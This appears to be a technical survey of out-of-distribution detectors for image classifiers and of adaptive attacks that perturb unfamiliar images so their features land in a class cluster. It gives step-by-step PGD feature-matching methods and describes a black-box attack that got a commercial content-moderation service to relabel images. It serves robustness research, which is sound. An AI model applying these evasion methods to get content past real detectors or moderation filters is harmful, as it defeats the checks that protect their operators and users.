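# Adaptive Attacks That Move Out-of-Distribution Inputs into In-Distribution Feature Clusters

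## Class clusters and the detectors that measure distance to them

An image classifier assigns one of a fixed list of classes to every picture, including pictures that show none of them. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that confidently assigns a picture of a crab to the class "clapping". Inputs of the kind the classifier trained on are called in-distribution, and inputs that belong to none of the classes or data sources in the training set are called out-of-distribution (OOD). OOD detection is the task of telling the two apart. A detector runs alongside the classifier and rejects inputs that look OOD before anyone acts on the label.

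Late in training, a classifier's internal representations of each class shrink into a tight cluster, and OOD images usually fall outside these clusters. Many detectors, known as feature-geometry detectors, measure how far an input's representation lies from those of the training data and reject the input if it is too far. This works on unaltered images, but an attacker who can alter the pixels even slightly can move an image's representation into a cluster, and the detector then accepts the image.

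### Penultimate features and neural collapse

In a deep classifier with $C$ classes, a long stack of layers turns an image $x$ into a vector $h(x)$ of $p$ numbers, called the penultimate features. A final linear layer computes one number per class, the logit $w_c^\top h + b_c$, and the class with the largest logit becomes the label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) uses a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, trained on small photographs, with $p = 512$. The class mean $\mu_c$ is the average of $h$ over the training images of class $c$, and the global mean $\mu_G$ is the average over all training images.

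Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens to these vectors when training continues after the network labels every training image correctly. Engineers commonly continue training at that point because the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) is still above zero. Across three network architectures, seven image datasets and 480 trained networks, Papyan and colleagues saw the same four-part arrangement emerge, which they named neural collapse.

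In variability collapse (NC1), the features of each class shrink onto their class mean, so the within-class covariance vanishes:

$$\Sigma_W = \mathrm{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top \to 0.$$

The class means meanwhile spread out symmetrically around the global mean (NC2). Their distances from $\mu_G$ become equal, and so do the angles between them:

$$\cos(\mu_c-\mu_G,\ \mu_{c'}-\mu_G) \to -\frac{1}{C-1} \quad \text{for } c \neq c'.$$

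The final layer lines up with the means (NC3), so that each weight vector points the same way as its centred class mean:

$$\frac{w_c}{\lVert w_c\rVert} - \frac{\mu_c-\mu_G}{\lVert \mu_c-\mu_G\rVert} \to 0.$$

And the network's decision reduces to picking the nearest class mean (NC4):

$$\arg\max_c\,(w_c^\top h + b_c) \to \arg\min_c \lVert h-\mu_c\rVert.$$

The arrangement in NC2 is a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF. Up to rotation and scale, its points are the columns of $\sqrt{C/(C-1)}\,(I-\tfrac{1}{C}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top)$. If $C$ unit vectors have the same cosine $\rho$ between every pair, the squared length of their sum is $C + C(C-1)\rho$. This cannot be negative, so $\rho$ is at least $-1/(C-1)$. The simplex ETF attains that bound, so its vectors are as spread out as $C$ equiangular vectors can be. The angle between class means is 180 degrees with two classes,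 120 degrees with three, about 96 degrees with ten, and barely more than 90 degrees with a thousand.

The centred means also sum to zero, so they span at most $C-1$ dimensions. With ten classes and 512 features, the class structure occupies 9 dimensions, and several detectors exploit the fact that training images hardly vary in the other 503.

For detection, it matters that Papyan and colleagues computed their statistics on training images. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) repeated the measurement on test images, which come from the same source but were not used in training. They divided the average squared distance of a feature vector from its class mean by the average squared distance of the class means from the global mean. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, this ratio fell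 towards zero for training images but stayed well above zero for test images. The test features kept a non-negligible spread in every combination of dataset and architecture they tried, even when a test image counted as collapsed if it was near any class centre, including the wrong one. The test clusters did tighten as the training set grew from 12,500 to 50,000 images. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review, also treats collapse on test data as dependent on the data and too weak a basis for explaining generalization.

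A detector has to accept new in-distribution images, whose features scatter around the class means. Its acceptance region is therefore much wider than the training clusters, which have collapsed almost to points, and an attacker only has to move an input's features into that region.

Detection does not require full collapse either. In *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, Liu and Qin (2023) tracked a ResNet-18 as it trained on CIFAR-10. They found that early in training, the features of CIFAR-10 test images were already closer in angle to the weight vector of their predicted class than the features of images from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

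### Thresholds, FPR95 and AUROC

Each detector reduces $h(x)$ to one number $S(x)$ and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$. In the most common form, also used in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), the detector accepts the input if $S(x)\ge\lambda$ and rejects it otherwise. The engineer sets $\lambda$ using only in-distribution data, typically so that 95% of it is accepted, because nobody knows in advance which OOD inputs will appear.

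FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as in-distribution at that threshold, so lower is better. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random in-distribution input as more familiar than a random OOD input. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and random guessing gives 50%.

Suppose a detector scores 20 in-distribution images and 10 OOD images, with high scores meaning familiar. Eighteen of the in-distribution images score above 80, one scores 60 and one scores 40. Among the OOD images, one scores 70, one 65, one 50, and the other seven score below 30. To accept 95% of the in-distribution images, which is 19 of 20, the threshold must be 60. Two of the ten OOD images score above that, so FPR95 is 20%. AUROC is the fraction of the 200 pairs of one in-distribution and one OOD image in which the in-distribution image scores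 higher. The eighteen high-scoring images score higher than all ten OOD images (180 pairs), the image at 60 scores higher than eight, and the image at 40 scores higher than seven, so AUROC is 195 of 200, or 97.5%.

Some papers report the true negative rate at a 95% true positive rate, which equals 100% minus FPR95. A true negative rate of 54.5% is therefore an FPR95 of 45.5%.

### The scores

The Mahalanobis score comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It treats each class as a Gaussian cloud around its mean, with one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes, and takes the negated distance to the closest cloud:

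$$M(x) = \max_c\ -(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c).$$

The inverse covariance gives a displacement less weight in directions where training features vary a lot and more weight where they vary little. OOD features tend to deviate in the low-variance directions. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set, the score on penultimate features alone reached an AUROC of 93.92%, against 89.88% for the baseline, which uses the classifier's highest class probability. Combining scores from several layers and preprocessing each test image raised the AUROC to 99.14%. The preprocessing moved the image one small gradient step towards its nearest class before scoring, because Lee and colleagues found that this widened the gap between in-distribution and OOD inputs. An attacker changes images in much the same way, but takes more steps and changes only images that the detector should reject.

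Those results are from 2018, and the score has performed unevenly since. When Sun and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 against five OOD sets in 2022, its FPR95 was 6.02% on one and 83.50% on another. They also found that the features of each class do not follow a Gaussian distribution. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, attribute much of the inconsistency to the lengths of the feature vectors, which vary strongly in a way the Gaussian model does not allow for. Scaling every vector to unit length before computing the score consistently improved results across 44 models.

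The relative Mahalanobis score addresses a different failure. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, looked at OOD inputs that resemble the training data, such as CIFAR-10 pictures shown to a network trained on CIFAR-100, a sister dataset with a hundred other classes. They split the distance into a sum over the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$. Only the 120 directions of largest variance separated the two datasets. The many remaining directions contributed about the same amount for both, and their sum swamped the useful part. So they subtracted a background distance $\mathrm{MD}_0$, measured to a single Gaussian that ignores class labels:

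$$C^{\mathrm{RMD}}(x) = -\min_k\,\{\mathrm{MD}_k(h)-\mathrm{MD}_0(h)\}.$$

The uninformative directions then cancel, and AUROC on that task rose from 74.98% to 81.08%. But on a large transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, plain distance did slightly better, 94.42% against 93.09%. A later paper on attacking such detectors, *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022), defines the relative score in the same way.

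Sun and colleagues drop the Gaussian assumption altogether. They scale each feature vector to unit length, $z = h/\lVert h\rVert$, store the vectors of all training images, and score a new input by its distance to the $k$-th closest one:

$$S(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)}\rVert.$$

With $k=50$ for CIFAR-10, an in-distribution image has at least fifty training images near it in direction, while an OOD image tends to lie in a sparse region. The nearest-neighbor score had an average FPR95 of 29.15% on the same CIFAR-10 network and five OOD sets, compared with 37.94% for the Mahalanobis score.

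The residual is the part of a feature vector that lies outside the subspace of the training features. Wang and colleagues first move the origin to a point $o$, chosen so that the bias terms drop out of the logits. They find the principal subspace, meaning the directions along which training features vary most, and collect the leftover directions in a matrix $R$. The residual is $r(x)=RR^\top(h-o)$. Its length alone makes a usable score, since training features barely extend into those directions and OOD features often do. But it carries no information about which class an input resembles, and Wang and colleagues blame this for its weakness on iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs in which the differences from the known classes are subtle. ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, therefore treats the scaled residual as the logit of an invented extra class and computes that class's probability:

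$$\mathrm{ViM}(x)=\frac{e^{\alpha\lVert r(x)\rVert}}{\sum_{c=1}^{C}e^{l_c}+e^{\alpha\lVert r(x)\rVert}},$$

where $l_c$ are the ordinary logits and the constant $\alpha$ brings the average residual up to the size of the average top logit. Ranking inputs by ViM is the same as ranking them by $\alpha\lVert r(x)\rVert-\ln\sum_c e^{l_c}$. An input looks OOD if it sticks out of the training subspace or if no class claims it strongly. On one large ImageNet classifier (ImageNet being the standard dataset of a thousand everyday categories), the average AUROC over four OOD sets was 90.91%, with the best competitor at 86.62%.

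NECO uses the complementary part of the vector. Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, reported a fifth regularity alongside the four of neural collapse: as training goes on, the average OOD feature vector becomes nearly perpendicular to every class mean. They observed it on two networks trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 and SVHN as the OOD data. If that holds, projecting an OOD vector onto the top principal directions of the training features leaves almost nothing, and the score is the share of the vector's length that survives the projection $P$:

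$$\mathrm{NECO}(x)=\frac{\lVert P h\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

For transformers, NECO multiplies the ratio by the largest logit. Its theorem concerns the mean of the OOD features, so individual OOD inputs need not score zero, and performance varies accordingly. On an ImageNet transformer, NECO averaged an AUROC of 94.05% and an FPR95 of 27.51%. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, it averaged 79.42% and 70.03%. This was the best average of any method in the comparison, but NECO still accepted about seven in ten OOD images as in-distribution with no attacker involved.

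The detector of Liu and Qin, which they call NCI and which appeared at the CVPR conference in 2025, draws on collapse most directly. NC1 and NC3 together imply that a centred training feature $h-\mu_G$ ends up as a multiple of the weight vector of its class. NC2 implies that the features must also have some length, because a simplex ETF cannot fit near the origin. OOD inputs played no part in training, so nothing pushes their features towards a weight vector or outwards. With $c$ as the predicted class, the score adds the two pieces of evidence:

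$$S(x)=\cos(w_c,\ h-\mu_G)\,\lVert w_c\rVert+\alpha\lVert h\rVert_1.$$

The cosine measures closeness in angle, and the last term, the sum of the absolute feature values, filters out vectors near the origin. Liu and Qin chose an angle over a straight-line distance because training of ordinary networks stops before the scaling between features and weights settles. At epoch 50 of the CIFAR-10 run, their method separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 94.44%, compared with 91.27% using the classifier's confidence.

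Higher scores do not mean the same thing in all these formulas, and an attack that gets the direction wrong pushes an OOD image toward rejection. Wang and colleagues flag an input as OOD when its ViM score is above the threshold, and *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) uses the same convention. With the other scores, an input is flagged when its score is below the threshold. An attacker who wants an OOD image accepted therefore has to raise the Mahalanobis score and lower the ViM score. The name ViM also does not always refer to the same formula, since Ben Ammar and colleagues write it as the residual length alone, without the logits.

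| Score | In-distribution inputs score | What the detector stores from training |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, Lee and colleagues | high | class means, shared covariance |
| Relative Mahalanobis, Ren and colleagues | high | the same, plus global mean and covariance |
| $k$-th nearest neighbour, Sun and colleagues | high | unit-length features of every training image |
| Residual and ViM, Wang and colleagues | low | origin, principal subspace; for ViM also $\alpha$ and the final layer |
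| NECO, Ben Ammar and colleagues | high | principal directions |
| NCI, Liu and Qin | high | global mean, final-layer weights, $\alpha$ |

None of these detectors is consistently the best on clean inputs. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one architecture, each trained on ImageNet with a different recipe, and found that the ranking depended on the recipe. Under modern recipes, detectors that use feature geometry held up comparatively well, while those that use the classifier's outputs got worse by more.

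### What the attacker may change and know

A threat model specifies what an attacker can do, so that experiments can be compared. Here the attacker can change the input but not the network's weights, the class means or the threshold. Starting from an image $x$, the attacker may submit any image $x'$ within a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, usually a cap on the change to each pixel. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang et al., 2023) uses the customary value for CIFAR images, $\epsilon=8/255$, which is eight steps on the 256-step brightness scale and rarely noticeable to a person. It also uses a budget of 128/255 on the total (Euclidean) size of the change. Results under the two kinds of budget are not interchangeable. Attackers usually search within the budget using projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes a series of small gradient steps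 on the pixels.

Attackers differ more in knowledge than in budget. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and everything in the right-hand column of the table, and can run an end-to-end attack, which differentiates through the whole detector from pixels to final score. An attacker with a held-out copy has a separate network trained on similar data, computes the perturbation using only that network, and submits the result to the deployed network. This can work because, as Su and colleagues note, perturbations in many cases transfer from one network to another. A black-box attacker can only submit images and observe the output, which may be a score or just an accept-or-reject decision.

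Attacks also differ, independently of the attacker's access, in whether they take the detector into account. An oblivious attack targets only the classifier's label, and any effect on the detector is accidental. An adaptive attack optimizes against the detector itself. A detector that catches oblivious attacks may have no defence against adaptive ones, so a reported success rate means little without knowing which kind the experimenters ran.

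The attacker can also choose whether to get an OOD input accepted or an in-distribution input rejected. Krumpl and colleagues mention a food-sorting line that encounters foreign material. If the detector accepts a foreign object, the line labels it as some food and passes it on, and if the detector rejects good food, the line discards it or stops. To get an OOD input accepted, the attacker must move its features into the accepted region around one class, and can pick whichever class is easiest. An in-distribution input is rejected if its features merely leave every accepted region. Experiments may attack the OOD inputs, the in-distribution inputs or both, and a robust AUROC, meaning an AUROC measured after attack within a stated budget, depends on that choice as well as on $\epsilon$.

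FPR95 and AUROC can respond very differently to an attack, as in the earlier example of 20 in-distribution and 10 OOD images. The threshold stays at 60 because the engineer set it on clean data. If the attacker raises three of the seven lowest OOD scores to 62, five of the ten OOD images pass, so FPR95 rises from 20% to 50%, while AUROC falls only from 97.5% to 94.5%. If the attacker instead raises all ten OOD scores above every in-distribution score, FPR95 is 100% and AUROC is 0%, which is far worse than chance.

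## How a small perturbation moves an unfamiliar input onto a class cluster

An attacker who wants an OOD image accepted can try to move its features to a class mean. Every class mean lies well inside a region that feature-geometry detectors accept, and the Mahalanobis score reaches its maximum, zero, there. The attacker searches for a small change to the pixels that brings the features close enough to one of these means for the detector to accept the image.

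### The attack step by step

Let $x$ be the OOD image, stored as $d$ numbers between 0 and 1 (three per pixel, one for each colour), and let $\delta$ be the attacker's change to it. For a target class $c$, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ L(\delta)=\tfrac12\lVert h(x+\delta)-\mu_c\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon,\quad 0\le x+\delta\le 1,$$

where $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value.

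The Jacobian $J$ is the $p\times d$ matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the rate at which feature $i$ changes as pixel value $j$ changes. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla L(\delta)=J(x+\delta)^\top\,\big(h(x+\delta)-\mu_c\big).$$

The vector in brackets is the remaining gap between the features and the target, and $J^\top$ converts it into one number per pixel value. For a 224×224 colour image and 512 features, the Jacobian has about 77 million entries, but the attacker doesn't need to compute the full matrix. Backpropagation, the routine that computes gradients during training, gives the product in a single backward pass.

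The sign step follows from the per-pixel cap. If no pixel value may move by more than $\alpha$ in one step, a step $v$ changes the loss by about $\nabla L^\top v$. This is most negative when every pixel value moves the full $\alpha$ against the sign of its own gradient. PGD repeats that step:

1. Pick a random starting $\delta$ within the budget.
2. Run the image through the network and compute $\nabla L(\delta)$.
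3. Replace $\delta$ with $\delta-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(\delta))$.
4. Clip every entry of $\delta$ to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, then clip $x+\delta$ to valid pixel values. This is the projection.
5. Return to step 2 until the loss stops falling.

Under a Euclidean budget, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking its sign, and shrinks $\delta$ back to length $\epsilon$ whenever it grows longer than that.

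Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, ran this update for 100 to 1,000 iterations, using a loss on the class label instead of the features. It usually converged within 100. Because the network is nonlinear, a run can also get stuck where the gradient vanishes but a gap remains. Attackers deal with this by using random restarts, which means running the procedure from several random starting points and keeping the best result.

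The attacker also has to choose $c$. With ten classes, running the search once per class takes little compute. With a thousand, the attacker would probably begin with the class that the network already predicts, or with the nearest few means. The choice can greatly affect the success rate. Sehwag and colleagues perturbed ImageNet pictures by up to 8/255 per pixel to attack an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The network gave 44.9% of them the intended label when the target was a random class, and 4.9% when the target was the class it had rated least likely. Results for random targets therefore understate what an attacker could do if any class would suffice.

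Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, perturbed one photograph until its features resembled those of a second, unrelated photograph, changing no pixel by more than 10/255. They tested 100 random pairs on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, and in 95% of them the network gave the altered photograph the second one's label. The position of the altered features matters more for detection. In 71% of pairs, they had the same three nearest neighbours as the second photograph's features, and in two further tests they did not look unusual for that neighbourhood.

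Sabour and colleagues started mostly from ImageNet photographs, so they showed that inputs can move between clusters, not that an outside input can move into one. The attack also transferred poorly to other networks, which misclassified 54% of the altered images on average, usually without giving the intended label. An attacker with only a substitute network therefore can't count on moving an input into a chosen cluster. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) generalized the target to any feature vector at any layer, which would include a class mean.

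### Why a small perturbation is often enough

For small changes, a network behaves approximately like a linear map:

$$h(x+\delta)\approx h(x)+J\delta.$$

To shift the features by $\Delta=\mu_c-h(x)$, the attacker must solve $J\delta=\Delta$, which is $p$ equations in $d$ unknowns. For a ResNet-18 on 224×224 images, $p=512$ and $d=150{,}528$, and even CIFAR images have 3,072 pixel values. If the rows of $J$ are linearly independent, a solution exists for every $\Delta$. There are infinitely many, because the attacker can add any vector from the null space of $J$, which is a pixel change that doesn't move the features.

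To find the shortest solution, split $\delta$ into a null-space part and a part perpendicular to it. The null-space part adds length and does nothing to the features, so the attacker drops it. The perpendicular part always has the form $J^\top a$, and substituting this into $J\delta=\Delta$ gives $JJ^\top a=\Delta$, so

$$\delta^\star=J^\top(JJ^\top)^{-1}\Delta=J^{+}\Delta.$$

The matrix $J^+$ is the pseudo-inverse of $J$.

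Take an image of four pixels and two features. The first feature is the sum of the pixels, and the second adds pixels 1 and 3 and subtracts pixels 2 and 4:

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta=\begin{pmatrix}0.10\\0.06\end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $JJ^\top$ is four times the identity, so $\delta^\star=\tfrac14J^\top\Delta=(0.04,\,0.01,\,0.04,\,0.01)$. Two of these changes exceed a budget of 8/255, about 0.031. If each pixel is repeated 100 times with the same sensitivities, the image has 400 pixels and the required changes shrink to 0.0004 and 0.0001, because many small changes add up to the same shift in the features. Real networks average over pixels to some extent, so higher resolution helps the attacker less than in this example.

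The singular value decomposition writes the Jacobian as $J=\sum_i s_i u_i v_i^\top$, where a unit change to the pixels along $v_i$ moves the features by $s_i$ along $u_i$. The length of the shortest solution is then

$$\lVert\delta^\star\rVert^2=\sum_i\frac{(u_i^\top\Delta)^2}{s_i^2}.$$

A shift in feature space requires only a small input perturbation if it points along directions with large singular values, but a large one if much of it points along directions with small singular values. The nearest class mean in feature space is therefore not always the one that takes the smallest perturbation to reach.

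In *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) computed the full 1,024 × 150,528 Jacobian of ImageBind, a large model that maps each image to a vector of 1,024 numbers, at a photograph. A few directions dominated the Jacobian. The rates at which the output changed along the right singular vectors $v_i$ matched the singular values well, so the linear model was accurate close to the photograph. The output changed about a hundred times faster along the directions that the matching attack followed than along random directions, and about ten thousand times faster than along null-space directions.

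Random noise moves an input towards a class cluster much less than an attack of the same size does. *Intriguing Differences Between Zero-Shot and Systematic Evaluations of Vision-Language Transformer Models* (2024) applies the same linear approximation to Gaussian pixel noise. Under this approximation, the outputs for noisy copies of an image form a Gaussian cloud centred on the output for the clean image, so on average the noise doesn't move them towards a class mean.

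Salman and colleagues also minimized the loss $L$ itself, with the output for another image as the target. This worked for every image they tried, including random ones, and the changes were too faint to see until multiplied by 50. However, they did not set a fixed budget, and ImageBind's output is not the penultimate layer of a classifier trained to collapse. Their experiments therefore support the Jacobian argument but do not measure how well an attack on a feature-geometry detector would work.

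PGD uses $J^\top$ where the exact linear solution uses $J^+$. This works because a small gradient step $\eta J^\top\Delta$ shifts the features by $\eta JJ^\top\Delta$, and the inner product of that shift with $\Delta$ is $\eta\lVert J^\top\Delta\rVert^2$, which is never negative. *Generalizing Across Domains via Cross-Gradient Training* (2018) makes the same substitution, borrowing it from inverse kinematics, which calculates the joint movements that put a robot's hand in a given place. In the linear model, plain gradient descent from $\delta=0$ with small steps converges to $\delta^\star$. Each step multiplies the part of the gap along $u_i$ by $1-\eta s_i^2$, so the parts with small singular values close last. That may be why Salman and colleagues needed about 3,000 iterations at their largest step size and 25,000 at their smallest.

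*Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers* (2024) shows that the first layer of a vision transformer has a null space, and that noise drawn from it does not change the model's predictions. An attacker can also add components from this null space to shrink the largest entries of $\delta^\star$, which helps under a per-pixel cap, or to pass another check on the image without changing the features.

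### When the argument fails

The pseudo-inverse formula requires $J$ to have $p$ independent rows, but $J$ may have fewer. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. If all the units that feed into a feature are off at $x$, the corresponding row of $J$ is zero, and no small change to the pixels moves that feature. A larger change might switch a unit back on, but the gradient at $x$ gives no information about which change would.

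Even when a solution exists, it may be larger than the attack allows. The input change must have length at least $\lVert\Delta\rVert/s_{\max}$, where $s_{\max}$ is the largest singular value, and it can be far longer if $\Delta$ has a sizeable component along a direction with a small singular value. Limits on pixel values also rule out some changes, since a black pixel can only get brighter.

The linear approximation holds only near the point where the attacker computed $J$. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it doesn't need one approximation to cover the whole path. PGD still stops wherever the remaining gap is perpendicular to every shift that $J$ can produce. Salman and colleagues found that the output changed roughly linearly from the original image to the matched one, which suggests that curvature was a minor obstacle for that model.

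The attacker only has to move the features into the acceptance region, not exactly onto $\mu_c$. It can therefore often leave a weak direction unmatched, unless the detector gives that direction a lot of weight.

### Attacks that start from unfamiliar images

Sehwag and colleagues ran the first systematic tests of perturbed OOD inputs. They attacked 11 networks trained on three datasets, starting from several sources that each network had not trained on. Their loss rewarded confident classification as a chosen class. In a collapsed network, the final-layer weights line up with the class means, so this loss pushes features in the direction of the chosen class's mean. It does not determine how far along that direction they end up.

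They used a perturbation budget even though an OOD image has no correct label to preserve. An attacker may need the image to keep its content, for example so that a harmless image still looks harmless. The budget also measures how close a successful input lies to an arbitrary starting point. For pure noise, they note, an attacker could get better results by dropping the budget.

The experiments tested two detectors on CIFAR-10 networks. ODIN thresholds the highest class probability after rescaling the logits and slightly adjusting the image. The other is a confidence-calibrated classifier, trained to give uniform probabilities on synthetic OOD images. The table lists each detector's FPR95 on the attacked images, in percent.

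| Starting images | ODIN, 8/255 | ODIN, 16/255 | Calibrated classifier, 8/255 | Calibrated classifier, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8 | 97.4 | 46.4 | 47.5 |
| VOC12 photographs | 74.4 | 97.4 | 47.1 | 47.2 |
| Internet photographs | 81.6 | 98.7 | 42.5 | 45.4 |
| MNIST handwritten digits | 72.6 | 99.8 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 0 | 4.2 | 20.9 | 21.9 |

On a DenseNet, ODIN detected more than 78% of the images from every source before the attack. With a perturbation of 16/255, the attack evaded ODIN almost completely, except when it started from noise. When Sehwag and colleagues switched to a wide residual network, ODIN accepted close to 100% of the attacked noise images as well.

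Against the calibrated classifier, acceptance stayed well below 100% even when they removed the budget. They suspected that the network's gradients were uninformative, so the search may have missed inputs that would have succeeded. A later experiment supports this. In *An Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2020) attacked the same kind of detector on the same architecture, VGG13, but matched the vector that enters the network's classifier module instead of optimizing for a class label. Starting from noise, the attack reduced the detector's AUROC to 57.6% on CIFAR-10 and 50.1% on SVHN. The budgets and metrics differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a loss on the features avoids the last part of the network, where gradients of the class probabilities may have been flat.

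Adversarial training, which makes a network less sensitive to small changes, protected in-distribution images better than OOD ones, except for MNIST digits. At 8/255 it cut the success rate of attacks from CIFAR-10 images from 100% to 22.9%. Attacks still succeeded 54.9% of the time from VOC12 photographs and 87.9% from Gaussian noise, but only 5.1% from MNIST digits. The training covers neighbourhoods of the training images, and the Jacobian at a distant image can apparently stay large.

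Sehwag and colleagues also attacked a commercial content-moderation service run by Clarifai. They could see only its output probabilities, not its features, so they couldn't match features directly. Instead, they estimated gradients by making small changes to the input and measuring how the probabilities changed. The service initially labeled all 30 of their starting images, which were digits, clothing pictures and noise, as "safe". They moved every image into each of the four other categories, using about 3,000 queries on average.

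### Matching the features of one familiar image

Liang and colleagues aimed at a specific in-distribution image instead of a class mean. They take an OOD image $x'_{\text{out}}$ and an in-distribution image $x_{\text{in}}$, add random noise within the budget to the OOD image, and minimize

$$\lVert h(x_{\text{out}})-h(x_{\text{in}})\rVert^2$$

over all $x_{\text{out}}$ within Euclidean distance $\epsilon$ of $x'_{\text{out}}$. Each run took 10,000 steps of size $\epsilon/100$, and clipping kept the result within the budget and the valid pixel range. If the features match, every detector that computes its score from them alone must give both images the same score, whatever its formula.

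Their main experiment used two networks pretrained on ImageNet: ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which has 1,024 penultimate features. The targets were 1,000 ImageNet images from 200 categories. The starting images were a chest X-ray, a lung CT scan and an image of random noise. From each one Liang and colleagues made 1,000 perturbed copies, one for every target, so that a single X-ray took on the features of a thousand different photographs. For each copy they computed a relative error,

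$$\frac{\mathrm{mean}_i\,|z_{\text{out},i}-z_{\text{in},i}|}{\max_i|z_{\text{in},i}|},$$

where $z$ is the feature vector. Most errors were below 0.1% on both networks. The denominator is the largest feature, so the error relative to a typical feature would be higher.

They then tested the highest-class-probability baseline on the matched images. Its AUROC was:

| Network | X-ray | CT scan | Random noise |
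|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 64.3% | 63.3% | 50.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 63.8% | 65.1% | 50.0% |

Only the noise column is close to 50%, although Liang and colleagues describe all these figures that way. On the medical images, the detector could still partly tell the two groups apart. An AUROC of 64% would result, for example, if 28% of the attacks failed outright and the other 72% matched perfectly, or if the attacked images had slightly but consistently lower confidence.

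The budget also varied with the starting image. It was 5 for the X-ray and the CT scan on both networks, but for noise it was 20 on ResNet-18 and 30 on DenseNet-121. On a 0-to-1 pixel scale, a Euclidean length of 5 spread over 150,528 pixel values is a root-mean-square change of about 3/255, while 20 and 30 correspond to about 13/255 and 20/255. The two 50.0% figures, both for noise, therefore came with budgets four and six times as large, so the table can't separate the effect of the starting image from the effect of the budget. The X-ray and CT results are more informative because a budget of 5 is modest. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 would give a length of about 12.

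Perfect matching can lower a detector's AUROC only to 50%, because the attacked images then have exactly the same scores as their 1,000 targets, including the low-scoring ones. An attacker who aims at a class mean can in principle push the AUROC towards 0%, because the mean scores higher under Mahalanobis distance than nearly any real image.

Liang and colleagues also matched noise images to all 12,630 test images for a traffic-sign classifier with 128 features, and most errors were again below 0.1%. They then attacked nine published detectors, including the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector. In many of these tests, the images were only 32×32 and the budget was 10, which allows a root-mean-square change of about 46/255 that is easy to see.

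Large perturbation budgets cause another problem, which arose in an attack on JEM, a classifier also trained as a generative model of images. Many of the images the attack produced from noise looked like real CIFAR-10 images, so a detector would have been right to accept them. The attack therefore started from a colour spiral instead of noise.

### What the counting argument proves

Liang and colleagues explain their results with a counting argument. A 224×224 colour image has $256^{150528}=2^{1204224}$ possible values, while a vector of 512 numbers in 32-bit precision has at most $2^{16384}$. By the pigeonhole principle, an enormous number of images must share feature vectors. Because OOD images vastly outnumber in-distribution ones, they conclude that in-distribution feature vectors almost certainly have OOD images mapped to them too.

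The pigeonhole principle alone proves only that some images collide. To show that OOD images collide with in-distribution features, the paper also assumes that the network maps each OOD image to a feature vector chosen uniformly at random and independently of the others. The paper calls this a worst-case analysis, but no trained network behaves that way. Networks are continuous, so similar images have similar features, and there may be many feature vectors that no image can produce.

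The counting argument also leaves out distance. Within 8/255 of a given image, each pixel value can take up to 17 levels, which makes about $2^{615000}$ images, still vastly more than the number of feature vectors. So there are collisions inside the budget as well, but none of them need be in a class cluster. For example, if a network's only feature is the average of all pixel values, a vast number of images share each average. But an attacker who can change each pixel value by at most 8/255 can change the average by at most 8/255, so an image with an average of 0.2 can never reach a cluster at 0.6. Whether an attack can reach a cluster depends on how fast the features move compared with how far they have to go. The singular values of the Jacobian measure that speed, which the counting argument does not account for.

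Liang and colleagues also observe that for a single linear layer $z=Wx$, one can add a null-space vector of any size to an in-distribution image without changing its features, even if the image becomes unrecognizable. This proves that OOD images with in-distribution features exist, at least for linear layers, but they may lie anywhere in pixel space. Whether one lies near a particular X-ray has to be tested, and the experiment with a budget of 5 is much better evidence than the count.

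### Reconstruction error as a second check

Liang and colleagues point out that exact feature matching would not fool a detector based on an autoencoder, which compresses an image to a vector $z$ and then reconstructs an image $\hat x$ from it. The detector flags inputs that differ a lot from their reconstructions. If the attacker makes $z_{\text{out}}$ equal to $z_{\text{in}}$, the decoder must produce the same image for both. An X-ray with the features of a Santa Claus photograph would be reconstructed as Santa Claus, so the detector would flag it. They write that the attack helps to identify the OOD sample in that case, but they left the experiment to future work.

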